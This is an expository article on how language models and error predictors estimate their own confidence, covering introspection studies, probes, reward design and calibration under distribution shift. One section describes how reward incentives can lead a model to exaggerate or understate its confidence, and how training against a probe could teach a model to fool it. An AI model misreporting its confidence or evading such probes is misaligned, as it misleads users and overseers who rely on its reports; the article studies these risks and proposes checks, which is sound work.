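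Lindsey tested models by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to their internal activations and asking whether they detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later identified internal components that affect such reports even when the visible text stays the same.

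### Swapping the base model

Suppose the ecologist replaces the base model with another that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. Half of the photographs were taken during the day and half at night. The old model mislabels 10% of the day photographs and 30% of the night ones. For the new model, the rates are 30% and 10%.

A separate network that receives only the photograph still estimates 0.1 by day and 0.3 by night. The average still matches the overall error rate of 20%, but the ranking is now backwards, so the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.34. The network learned which photographs the old model got wrong, and its input doesn't show that the model has changed.

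A head or probe would receive different activations after the swap, so its estimates would probably change. They might get worse, because separately trained networks can encode the same information in different activations, and weights fitted to the old model may be useless on the new one.

A better test would compare one network before and after extra training that swapped its day and night errors but left its activations mostly similar. If the probe's estimates swapped too, the probe would be responding to something about the network itself. If they stayed at 0.1 and 0.3, it would probably be detecting the time of day, as the separate network does from the photograph.

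A language model can also state its confidence when asked how sure it is of an answer. When a new model replaces the old one, this stated confidence changes too, because the new model produces it. It may change for reasons unrelated to the errors, for instance because the new model gives high numbers more readily.

The table applies the four conditions to each kind of predictor.

| Predictor | Internal reading | Causal dependence | Privileged access | Influence on the model |
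|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network, input only | No | No | No | None |
| Head on shared layers | Yes | Possible | Possible | During joint training |
| Probe on a frozen model | Yes | Possible | Small at best in tests | None |
| Spoken confidence | Yes | Yes, in tests | Unsettled | Probably |

An engineer can use any of these estimates to influence a larger system, for example by sending difficult inputs to a person. The last column covers only the base model's own behavior.

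#### Evidence on spoken confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had the language model Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in answers to trivia questions. To test what determined these ratings, they took the model's activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Exchanging activations between two high-confidence answers didn't have this effect. The stated confidence therefore depends on an internal state that forms just after the answer, before the model reaches the request for a rating.

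That state may not be an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence, and only then told them that they could withdraw an answer and say "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted whether a model would withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when the models chose from a scale of verbal labels and 0.20 when they gave numbers. The difference was only 0.02 for the rescaled probabilities of the answer options.

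Stated confidence could predict whether a model withdraws its answer even if it contained only evidence about correctness, because the model might simply withdraw answers when its stated confidence is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted withdrawal but barely predicted correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to be largely a report of how likely the model is to keep its answer.

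There is also evidence that a model's internal confidence influences whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) added a "confidence" direction to Gemma's activations. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly toward high confidence. They derived the direction from questions that differed in how strongly the model favored answering over abstaining, so it may partly represent an inclination to abstain. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second, so the model was not much better on the questions it answered most readily.

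*Nudgeability* (2026) found a similar weakness in 18 combinations of model and task. When the wording expressed confidence instead of doubt, the share of problems that models delegated changed by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Their resulting choice of which problems to delegate had little to do with whether they could solve them unaided.

### Comparing a model's activations with other models'

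If someone retrained every predictor after the swap, even the separate network could learn the new model's error rates. One can test privileged access by keeping the errors fixed and changing which model's activations the probe receives. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with three language models of similar size: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The models answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). To predict Qwen's errors, for example, Ashuach and colleagues fitted one probe to Qwen's activations at the end of the question and others to Gemma's and Llama's activations for the same question. They also fitted a probe to an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers. They trained every probe on the same record of Qwen's right and wrong answers.

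The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. Each range covers the datasets in that subject. "Disagreements" are questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| Model whose errors are predicted | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
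|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own activations had no advantage over outside sources in predicting those models' errors. Gemma's had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors. Gemma's advantage may therefore come from representing the questions better rather than from information about itself.

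Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a real difference was hard to detect because the models agreed so often. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Evidence in Llama's activations that Llama will succeed is therefore also good evidence that Qwen will.

They therefore kept the probes trained on all questions but tested them only on disagreements. Training on disagreements alone could have taught an outside probe to predict the opposite of the outside model's success. On the disagreements, a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but no consistent advantage in mathematics.

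Probes on a model's own activations have a small advantage on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, a difference of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. These probes still did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.6.

The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A sign that Llama will succeed helps to predict Qwen's success on most questions, but it always predicts the wrong outcome on questions where the two models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone can't explain their result, because the outside probes lost more accuracy than the others, but some of that extra loss comes from how they chose the questions. The result is good evidence that activations contain information specific to the model, but it overstates how much that information would help on an ordinary mix of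 questions.

The factual advantage was near zero in early layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15, and grew in later ones. This fits the idea that the advantage arises as each model retrieves facts from memory. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any capable model can represent.

On factual questions, much of the probes' signal came from the subject matter. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K. In a smaller test with Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, the model's own activations had a significant advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not in Mintaka.

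#### Other comparisons with outsiders

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent advantage when a model predicted its own correctness. Agreement between models could have hidden a small advantage here too.

Studies of other kinds of self-prediction disagree about whether models have privileged access to their own behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped predict that behavior more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. The survey *Agentic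 Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that any privileged access is narrow, unreliable and dependent on the experimental setup.

### Hidden knowledge and recall

A model's activations can contain more than its answers express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. They say that a model has "hidden knowledge" if a score based on its internal states does this more often than any score based on its output probabilities.

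One study sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, and added the right answer if it wasn't among them. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A linear probe on the activations for each question and answer beat three output-based scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

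One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58 bus, and "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When asked to check individual answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be right. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

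The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the probe was trained on labeled answers and the output-based scores weren't. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions, which reduced the risk that the probe learned the facts themselves. A trained combination of the output-based scores would still have been a stronger baseline.

Hidden knowledge also differs from privileged access. Gekhman and colleagues compared a model's activations with its own outputs, and another model might identify the bus's manufacturer just as well. Hidden knowledge shows that a probe's estimate can fail the influence condition, because the activations favored "Volvo Buses" but the model was still far more likely to answer "BMW".

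#### Errors that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is correct. A model with no information about a certain Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, because "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together. The Chicago error uses a stored association, much as a correct answer would.

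Cheang and colleagues separated these kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the position where the model produces its answer. They called an error "associated" if the blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 were associated.

Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. Using the probability of the answer instead gave an even lower AUROC on associated errors, 0.49. When trained to refuse on examples of unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of such errors, but when trained on associated errors, it refused only 33% of them.

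Part of this difference follows from the definition, since Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But the similarity also appeared in measurements they hadn't used for the selection, such as the strength of the activations for the name. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of all answers and about 29% of errors in the most popular group.

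This agrees with *Masked by Consensus*, where a model's own activations had an advantage only for facts. Whether a model can recall something about Brenda Johnston is information about that model. A probe that detects this can meet the conditions of internal reading and causal dependence, but it detects recall, which is only a rough guide to correctness.

The Volvo example seems to conflict with this, because "BMW" is a typical associated error and the probe still rejected it. Timing may explain the difference. The probe in *Inside-Out* used activations from after the model had processed a proposed answer, while the probes of Cheang and colleagues used activations from before the model had written an answer. The model may be better at checking an answer than at predicting its own mistake.

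### Loose and strict uses of "self-report"

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a language model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They don't require privileged access, which some theories of human introspection also consider less important.

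It is reasonable to call a probe's output a self-report if it responds to the state that causes the model's errors. This standard is often enough for practical purposes. A car's oil light, for example, turns on when a sensor in the engine detects a drop in pressure. The light is useful to the driver even though a mechanic could measure the same pressure.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the lightweight definition includes too much. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but the person learned of the fever in a way anyone else could have. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount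 of computation or less.

One test of this used sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

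The computation requirement matters for probes because a probe adds very little computation to what the base model already does, while an outsider who predicts Qwen's errors from Llama's activations has to run Llama as well. A probe could therefore have an advantage at equal computation even where *Masked by Consensus* found none in accuracy.

An engineer who can read a model's activations can fit a probe to them without changing anything the model does, and the model doesn't receive the probe's output. Calling that output a self-report can suggest that the model knew it was wrong and answered anyway, when the probe may only have detected an unfamiliar name. "Internal estimate" is a safer term for the output of a head or probe. "Self-report" fits a model's stated confidence better, because the model itself produces the statement, but that confidence may not match the model's chance of being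 right.

### When the estimate earns a reward

Developers can train a model to state its confidence by rewarding accurate reports. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. One possible reward is

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves a general version of this result for bounded proper scoring rules.

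The penalty must be bounded because an unbounded one can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With log loss in place of squared loss, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, scores 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at zero confidence, scores 0.

Even the squared version gives right and wrong answers the same reward when their confidence is 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that such overlap can make training sensitive to the mix of data, and proposes a reward under which every right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

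The larger problem arises when the report also affects the reward in another way. Suppose a model gets a task only if it states a confidence of at least 0.8, and earns a bonus B for getting it. If its true chance of success is p, stating q instead lowers its expected score by (q − p)² under the squared score. At p = 0.6, stating 0.8 lowers the expected score by 0.04, so exaggerating increases the expected reward whenever B is greater than 0.04. The model need not intend to deceive, since training favors whatever earns more reward. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that proper scoring alone cannot generally remove this incentive when models compete for a limited number of places.

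With a bonus of just over 0.04, the model would report 0.8 for every task with a true chance of success between 0.6 and 0.8. If those chances are evenly spread, the tasks succeed 70% of the time. A user who knows about the bonus can read 0.8 as 0.7, which restores calibration, but can't tell a 0.6 task from a 0.79 task. In experiments on real tasks, *The Confidence Game* (2026) found that strategic incentives made language models' reports less calibrated and less informative, and that even a sophisticated user could recover only part of the loss.

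A model can also gain by understating its confidence, for example if it loses reward for failed tasks but not for declined ones. This is harder to detect because, in the setting of *The Confidence Game*, the user has to give the model a task to learn whether it would succeed. The user could check for understatement by assigning some low-confidence tasks anyway. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* proposes checking a limited number of outcomes and adjusting each model's reward to account for how its report affects which model gets the work.

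Training a probe on a frozen model doesn't reward either one for a low estimate. That changes if developers train the base model to reduce the probe's estimate. The model could then make fewer errors, or it could make the same errors but produce activations that lead the probe to give a lower estimate. Developers could check for the second outcome by comparing the probe's estimates with newly recorded errors. They could also keep a separate difficulty predictor that receives only the input, since training the base model can't change that input.

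## Why calibration can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what can preserve it

Suppose the ecologist puts a camera on a mountain pass, and photographs of animals in snow start to arrive. None of the old cameras stood in snow. The base model will probably make more mistakes than before, and the difficulty predictor's estimates should rise to match. A short argument gives reason to doubt that they will:

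1. The difficulty predictor learned from the base model's errors on familiar inputs.
2. It is a neural network too, so it also has to extrapolate when an input is unfamiliar.
3. It often works from the base model's own features, so the same input can mislead both.

If all three hold, the base model can mislabel the snow photographs while the difficulty predictor rates them as easy.

### How strong each premise is

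The old cameras provide no recorded losses for snow, so training doesn't penalize an estimate of 0.05 for a snow photograph, even if the base model gets most snow photographs wrong. But a night photograph from a new site may look much like the old night photographs, and then the old error rate may still apply. Researchers can also record errors on inputs unfamiliar to the base model by hiding some classes from it or damaging some of the images.

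A difficulty predictor can fail on unfamiliar inputs because it has to extrapolate. Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones alone. These networks are made of linear pieces, so their scores rise or fall in a straight line far from the training data. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, note that they are known to become overconfident there. A difficulty predictor can do the same. For example, a linear probe with a score of −2 outputs a difficulty of 0.12. If the probe's constant is zero and a strange input triples every activation, the score becomes −6 and the difficulty drops to 0.002. The way to avoid this is to give the predictor inputs that keep their meaning on unfamiliar data, such as distance from the training data. Even if the predictor has never seen snow, its own training set can include other examples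 that are far from the training data.

A difficulty predictor that relies on the base model's features can't tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if those features are the same for both. If the model's last layer has the same activations for a snow-covered rock as for a sleeping fox, every head or probe on that layer must give both the same difficulty. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that classifiers tend to discard information that doesn't help separate the training classes, even though it might have revealed an unfamiliar input. They see an advantage in building the uncertainty estimate from scratch. Another option is to use features from a large pretrained model. Gollakota and colleagues cite a loss predictor that uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Either choice removes the dependence on the base model's features, but the predictor still learns from the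 same training photographs and has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones.

So the two networks can fail together, but they don't have to. It depends on the kind of shift.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

For a covariate shift, let w(x) be the density of input x in the new data divided by its density in the old data. An input with w = 2 is twice as common as before. Multiplying the old density by w gives the new one, so any average over the new inputs is a weighted average over the old ones. Applying this to the gap between the actual loss L and the predicted loss G gives

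bias on the new data = average over old data of w(x) × (L − G)

This step relies on the covariate-shift assumption that the distribution of answers for a given input stays the same. Since the base model is fixed, the distribution of its losses on that input then stays the same too.

If a predictor is right on average for the old data, the unweighted average of L − G is zero, but the weighted average can still be far from zero. The earlier base model, for example, outputs 0.7 for every photograph. The old photographs were half day and half night, and the new ones are 10% day and 90% night, so the ratio w is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for day and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for night. A group-aware predictor outputs the true expected losses, 0.13 for day and 0.29 for night, while a group-blind one outputs 0.21 for every photograph.

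| Data | True average loss | Group-aware | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cameras | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| New cameras, 90% night | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.21 |
| The same, and fewer night photographs contain an animal | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the true loss rises to 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9 × 0.29 = 0.274. The group-aware estimate follows it without any new labels. The group-blind predictor was perfectly calibrated on the old data, but its bias is now

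0.5 × 0.2 × (0.13 − 0.21) + 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.29 − 0.21) = 0.064

#### Guarding against many mixes at once

Nobody knows in advance where the next camera will go, but we can choose a set of plausible density ratios and require the average of L − G, weighted by each one, to be near zero. This is the multicalibration condition with these ratios as the weights. For the model's own confidence, L − G equals (y − p) × g(p), so the bias is the average of w(x) × g(p) × (y − p). If we scale these weights to lie between −1 and 1 and their multicalibration error is at most M, the bias is at most M times the largest ratio.

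*Multi-CATE* (2024) calls this property universal adaptability and credits the idea to work from 2022. A predictor trained once gives an average estimate with little bias for any new mix of inputs within a broad class. The older approach estimates w itself by training a classifier on equal numbers of old and new photographs to tell them apart. The classifier's odds that a photograph is new are an estimate of w. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that this is impossible without new photographs at training time. A multicalibrated predictor doesn't need them, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites experiments in which such predictors did as well as reweighting, and often better.

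Being right on average is weaker than being calibrated. For an output of 0.1 to mean one mistake in ten at the new cameras, the weighted average must also be zero over only the inputs with an output of 0.1. The weights must therefore depend on the predictor's output as well as on w.

The set of plausible ratios may also miss the real one. If v is the closest ratio in the set, then

bias = average of v × (L − G) + average of (w − v) × (L − G)

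The multicalibration condition keeps the first term small. If losses are between 0 and 1, the second term is at most the average of |w − v|. The guarantee in *Multicalibration Boosting* similarly covers ratios in or near the chosen set.

When some inputs are much more common in the new data than in the old, a small contribution to the old average error can become a large contribution to the new one. Suppose night photographs were 1% of the old data and are 90% of the new. An error of 0.08 on each of them adds only 0.0008 to the old average, too little to notice, but 0.072 to the new one. A held-out set of 10,000 photographs from the old data would contain only about 100 taken at night, so their loss would be hard to estimate precisely.

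The old data contains no snow photographs, so the old density there is zero and w is undefined. Multicalibration constrains only weighted averages of errors on the old data, so it doesn't constrain the estimate on snow. If the base model still outputs 0.7 on snow, its true loss there is 0.09 if every snow photograph contains an animal and 0.49 if none does. With snow in a fifth of the new photographs, the overall loss could differ by 0.08 between these two cases, even though the training data is identical.

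### When the answers change too

In the last row of the table, the share of night photographs with an animal falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the expected loss for night photographs rises to 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.37. The group-aware predictor is now wrong as well, because it still predicts 0.29 at night, which was correct for every night photograph in its training data.

Whether such a change counts as a covariate shift depends on which inputs the predictor can distinguish. Suppose a tenth of the old night photographs were foggy, and an animal appeared in 5% of the foggy ones and 55% of the clear ones, for an overall rate of 50%. If half of the new night photographs are foggy, the overall rate falls to 30%, even though the rates for foggy and clear photographs stay the same. A predictor that can detect fog would output 0.47 for foggy nights and 0.27 for clear ones, and its average would rise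 to the correct 0.37. For a predictor that can only distinguish day from night, the relation between input and answer has changed, which is a good reason to use many features and many groups. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) identifies missing variables as a common source of such changes in tabular data.

That paper also extends multicalibration to shifts that change the relation between input and answer. The groups must then depend on both the input and the answer, and include their joint density ratios. A predictor that meets this condition can hardly be improved by adjusting its outputs for any one of the new distributions. The condition is very demanding because no single probability for night photographs can match both 0.5 and 0.3. A predictor can satisfy it only by relying on features whose relation to the answer stays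 stable, and the paper proves that the condition is equivalent to this kind of invariance.

### No method works for every shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a classifier's accuracy on new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data. Even if we know everything about the old data, including the labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions allow exactly one relation between the new inputs and their answers. If two relations are possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

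They illustrate this with two bell curves, but a camera trap works too. Half of the old photographs contain an animal. A dark shape appears in 80% of the photographs with an animal and 40% of those without, and the base model says "animal" whenever it finds one. Its error rate is 30%. At the new cameras, dark shapes appear in 72% of photographs instead of 60%. There are at least two explanations:

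- **Covariate shift:** a dark shape means an animal as often as before, namely two thirds of the time. The error rate is 0.72 × 1/3 + 0.28 × 1/4 = 31%.
- **Label shift:** animals look the same as before but are more common, and now appear in 80% of photographs. The error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 24%.

The unlabeled photographs are the same in both cases, but the error rate has gone up in one and down in the other, so a method that estimates the error rate from the photographs alone cannot be right about both.

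No difficulty predictor can stay calibrated under every shift for every base model. If one did, its average output on unlabeled photographs would equal the base model's error rate on them, and Garg and colleagues show that no method can always find that rate without labels.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that work on common shifts. Garg and colleagues propose one themselves, called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new inputs below that threshold as the estimate of the new error rate. For example, if 20% of old answers were wrong and 20% had a confidence below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 35% of new answers fall below it, the estimated error rate is 35%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of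 earlier methods. It must still fail on some shifts, such as those where the model makes all its new mistakes with high confidence.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz reach a similar view less formally. Two images can differ in endlessly many ways, and no set of features covers them all, so any system will fail to detect most kinds of novelty. They suggest that estimating uncertainty without strong assumptions is impossible.

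### Remedies and the shifts they cover

Every remedy therefore adds an assumption, or labels from the new setting.

| Remedy | Needed from the new setting | Shifts it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration over plausible ratios | Nothing | New mixes of familiar inputs |
| Density and variance features | Nothing | Unfamiliar inputs, if novelty raises the loss as it did in training |
| Simulated shifts | Nothing, or unlabeled inputs | Changes that affect the model much as the simulated ones do |
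| Novelty detector | Nothing | New kinds of object, if the detector notices them |
| Adaptive prior | Unlabeled inputs | Covariate shift, mainly within the range of the training data |
| Conformal risk control | Nothing | None by itself |
| Recalibration | Labels | Any, including changed answers |

### Density and variance features

Lahlou and colleagues designed their method, DEUP, with unfamiliar inputs in mind. With a fixed dataset, it follows the held-out recipe and then subtracts the noise estimate. The important change is in what the error predictor receives. Instead of the image, or in addition to it, the predictor can receive three features:

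- the log density of the input, which is low if the training data contain little like it
- the log variance of the predictions of a Bayesian model or ensemble
- a bit that is 1 if the input was in the base model's training set and 0 otherwise

The bit lets the predictor learn from training images as well, without treating their low losses as typical of new images.

The predictor also needs examples of novelty. Lahlou and colleagues made these from the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

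1. Hide two of the ten classes. Train a classifier, a density model and a variance model on the other eight.
2. Run all three on the hidden classes, and record the features and the classifier's loss.
3. Repeat with other classes hidden, for five rounds in all.
4. Train the error predictor on the recorded features and losses.
5. Retrain the classifier, density model and variance model on all ten classes, and use the error predictor with them.

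The classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so the right answer for an image from a hidden class is "no" to all of them. The loss is high if the classifier confidently assigns such an image to any class it knows.

They then tested the method on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which contains none of the ten classes. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on SVHN for a smaller and a larger base model.

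| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 | 0.401 |
| Error predictor, image only | 0.352 | 0.376 |
| Error predictor, image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Error predictor, density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Error predictor, density, variance and seen bit | 0.426 | 0.465 |

The error predictor that received only the image did worse than the ensemble, which is consistent with the extrapolation argument. Adding the image to density and variance also worsened the result, which fell from 0.419 to 0.382 for the smaller model. The predictor probably learned patterns from the image that held for animals and vehicles but not for house numbers. These results are some of the most direct evidence that the choice of inputs matters under shift.

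DEUP also ranked losses better than the other methods on all 16 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of the CIFAR-10 test images. Training it takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks.

These results are all about ranking, and a correlation of 0.43 is modest. They don't show that the predicted losses were the right size, and there is a reason to expect that they weren't. Lahlou and colleagues trained the error predictor on the logarithm of the loss because losses varied by several orders of magnitude. Training with squared error then teaches the predictor to estimate the average logarithm. If half of the losses are 0.01 and half are 1, converting that average back gives 0.1, while the true average loss is 0.505. In a separate experiment on how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, DEUP's estimates did have the right order of magnitude, while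 an ensemble consistently underestimated its errors.

DEUP assumes that low density and high variance relate to error in the same way for snow as they did for the hidden classes. However, distance from the training data can be a poor guide to difficulty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) gives the example of a classifier with one input and a boundary between two classes. The classifier will do well on distant inputs if the training data all lie near the boundary, but it may do badly in the middle if the data lie only at the extremes. DEUP can learn which case applies from its record of errors, but only if the hidden classes resemble the new inputs it will meet.

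### Simulated shifts

Hiding classes simulates new kinds of object, and blurring, pixelating or darkening familiar images simulates new conditions. The labels of the altered images are still known, so a difficulty predictor can train on the resulting losses.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, used this idea to correct a classifier's own confidence. They corrupted a held-out set at several intensities and used temperature scaling to fit a separate temperature at each one. For a batch of unlabeled new images, their method computes the average confidence, finds the corruption intensity with the closest average, and uses the temperature fitted at that intensity. Suppose the average confidence is 0.9 on clean images, 0.8 with mild pixelation and 0.7 with strong pixelation. If the average on the new batch is 0.71, the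 method uses the temperature for strong pixelation.

The simulated corruption can differ from the real one. In one example, the new images had an elastic distortion, and the pixelation level with average confidence closest to theirs also had the lowest calibration error. A simpler version fits one temperature to all the corrupted sets together and needs no new images. Salvador and colleagues report that this version worked about as well, and that both versions beat earlier methods on corrupted images, sketches of familiar objects, and shifts such as from synthetic to real images.

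Calibration based on average confidence assumes that two shifts with the same average confidence also have the same relation between confidence and accuracy. This is plausible for image damage that lowers the model's confidence. It fails if the new photographs show an unknown species that the model classifies as a fox with high confidence, because the average confidence may match that of the clean images. Earlier studies that Salvador and colleagues cite found that a network trained on some corruptions may not perform well on others, and a difficulty predictor trained on corrupted images could have the same weakness.

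### Combining difficulty with a novelty detector

A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an input is. The usual way to combine one with a classifier is to reject inputs that score above a threshold and trust the classifier on the rest. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that this treats every decision as certain, and that a bad novelty score can reject images that are easy to classify.

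Unified uncertainty calibration adds a "none of these" class to the classifier. It relabels the 5% of held-out images with the highest novelty scores as "none of these", then learns a curve that converts the novelty score into a score for that class. It applies the softmax to all the class scores together. Suppose three known classes have scores of 8, 2 and 1, and the converted novelty score is 6. The leading class then gets a probability of 0.88 and "none of these" gets 0.12. A high enough class score can therefore outweigh a high novelty score. This helps with easy but unusual images, but hurts when the classifier is overconfident far from its training data.

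The tests used ImageNet classifiers with several novelty scores. The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points, first with simple rejection and then with the unified method. One novelty score uses the classifier's largest class score, and another uses the distance to the nearest held-out images.

| Test images | Largest class score | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 6.2 → 5.6 | 7.3 → 6.5 |
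| Corrupted images, known classes | 48.0 → 47.6 | 55.0 → 56.6 |
| Artistic renditions, known classes | 56.3 → 55.3 | 54.5 → 57.4 |
| New classes that look similar (NINCO) | 40.3 → 37.0 | 35.1 → 31.0 |
| New classes that look different (iNaturalist) | 22.6 → 17.3 | 19.6 → 14.6 |

The method helps mostly on new classes. For known classes in an unusual form, it made little difference or did slight harm, and the errors remained very large. Part of that error comes from the scoring, which counts rejecting a corrupted image of a dog as a mistake because "dog" was the right answer. But the approach is also limited because a novelty detector responds to snow in an image whether or not the snow makes the base model wrong. It needs to be combined with a difficulty estimate on the same scale.

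### Priors that adapt to new inputs

In a Bayesian network, the prior is the distribution over the weights before training. Slavutsky and Blei let it depend on the new input.

Suppose a model gives a photograph the score a + b × height, where height is the camera's height above the ground in meters, and converts the score to a probability. If all the cameras in the data used to fit a and b were at 1 meter, the data determine only the sum a + b. The settings (a, b) = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 5) all give a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73 at that height. At 2 meters, they give scores of 1, 2 and 6, and probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.998.

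An ordinary Bayesian model averages over these settings, which gives 0.87 with equal weights. The adaptive prior multiplies the weight of each setting by p(1 − p), where p is the setting's probability for the new input. The factors are 0.197, 0.105 and 0.002, so the setting with the most extreme prediction gets almost no weight and the average falls to 0.78. On familiar inputs, the three settings agree, so the adaptive prior doesn't change the average.

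VIDS trains a network that takes a new input's features and outputs a distribution over the weights of the last layer. Training it requires shifted data, which VIDS creates by drawing many small random samples from the training set. A small sample often differs from the whole set by chance. If half of the photographs in the set were taken at night, a random sample of ten has about a 1% chance of containing exactly nine night photographs. The VIDS paper proves that with enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the new distribution, provided the new distribution stays within the range of the training data. The network is then trained to do well on all the samples, with a penalty if its performance varies between them.

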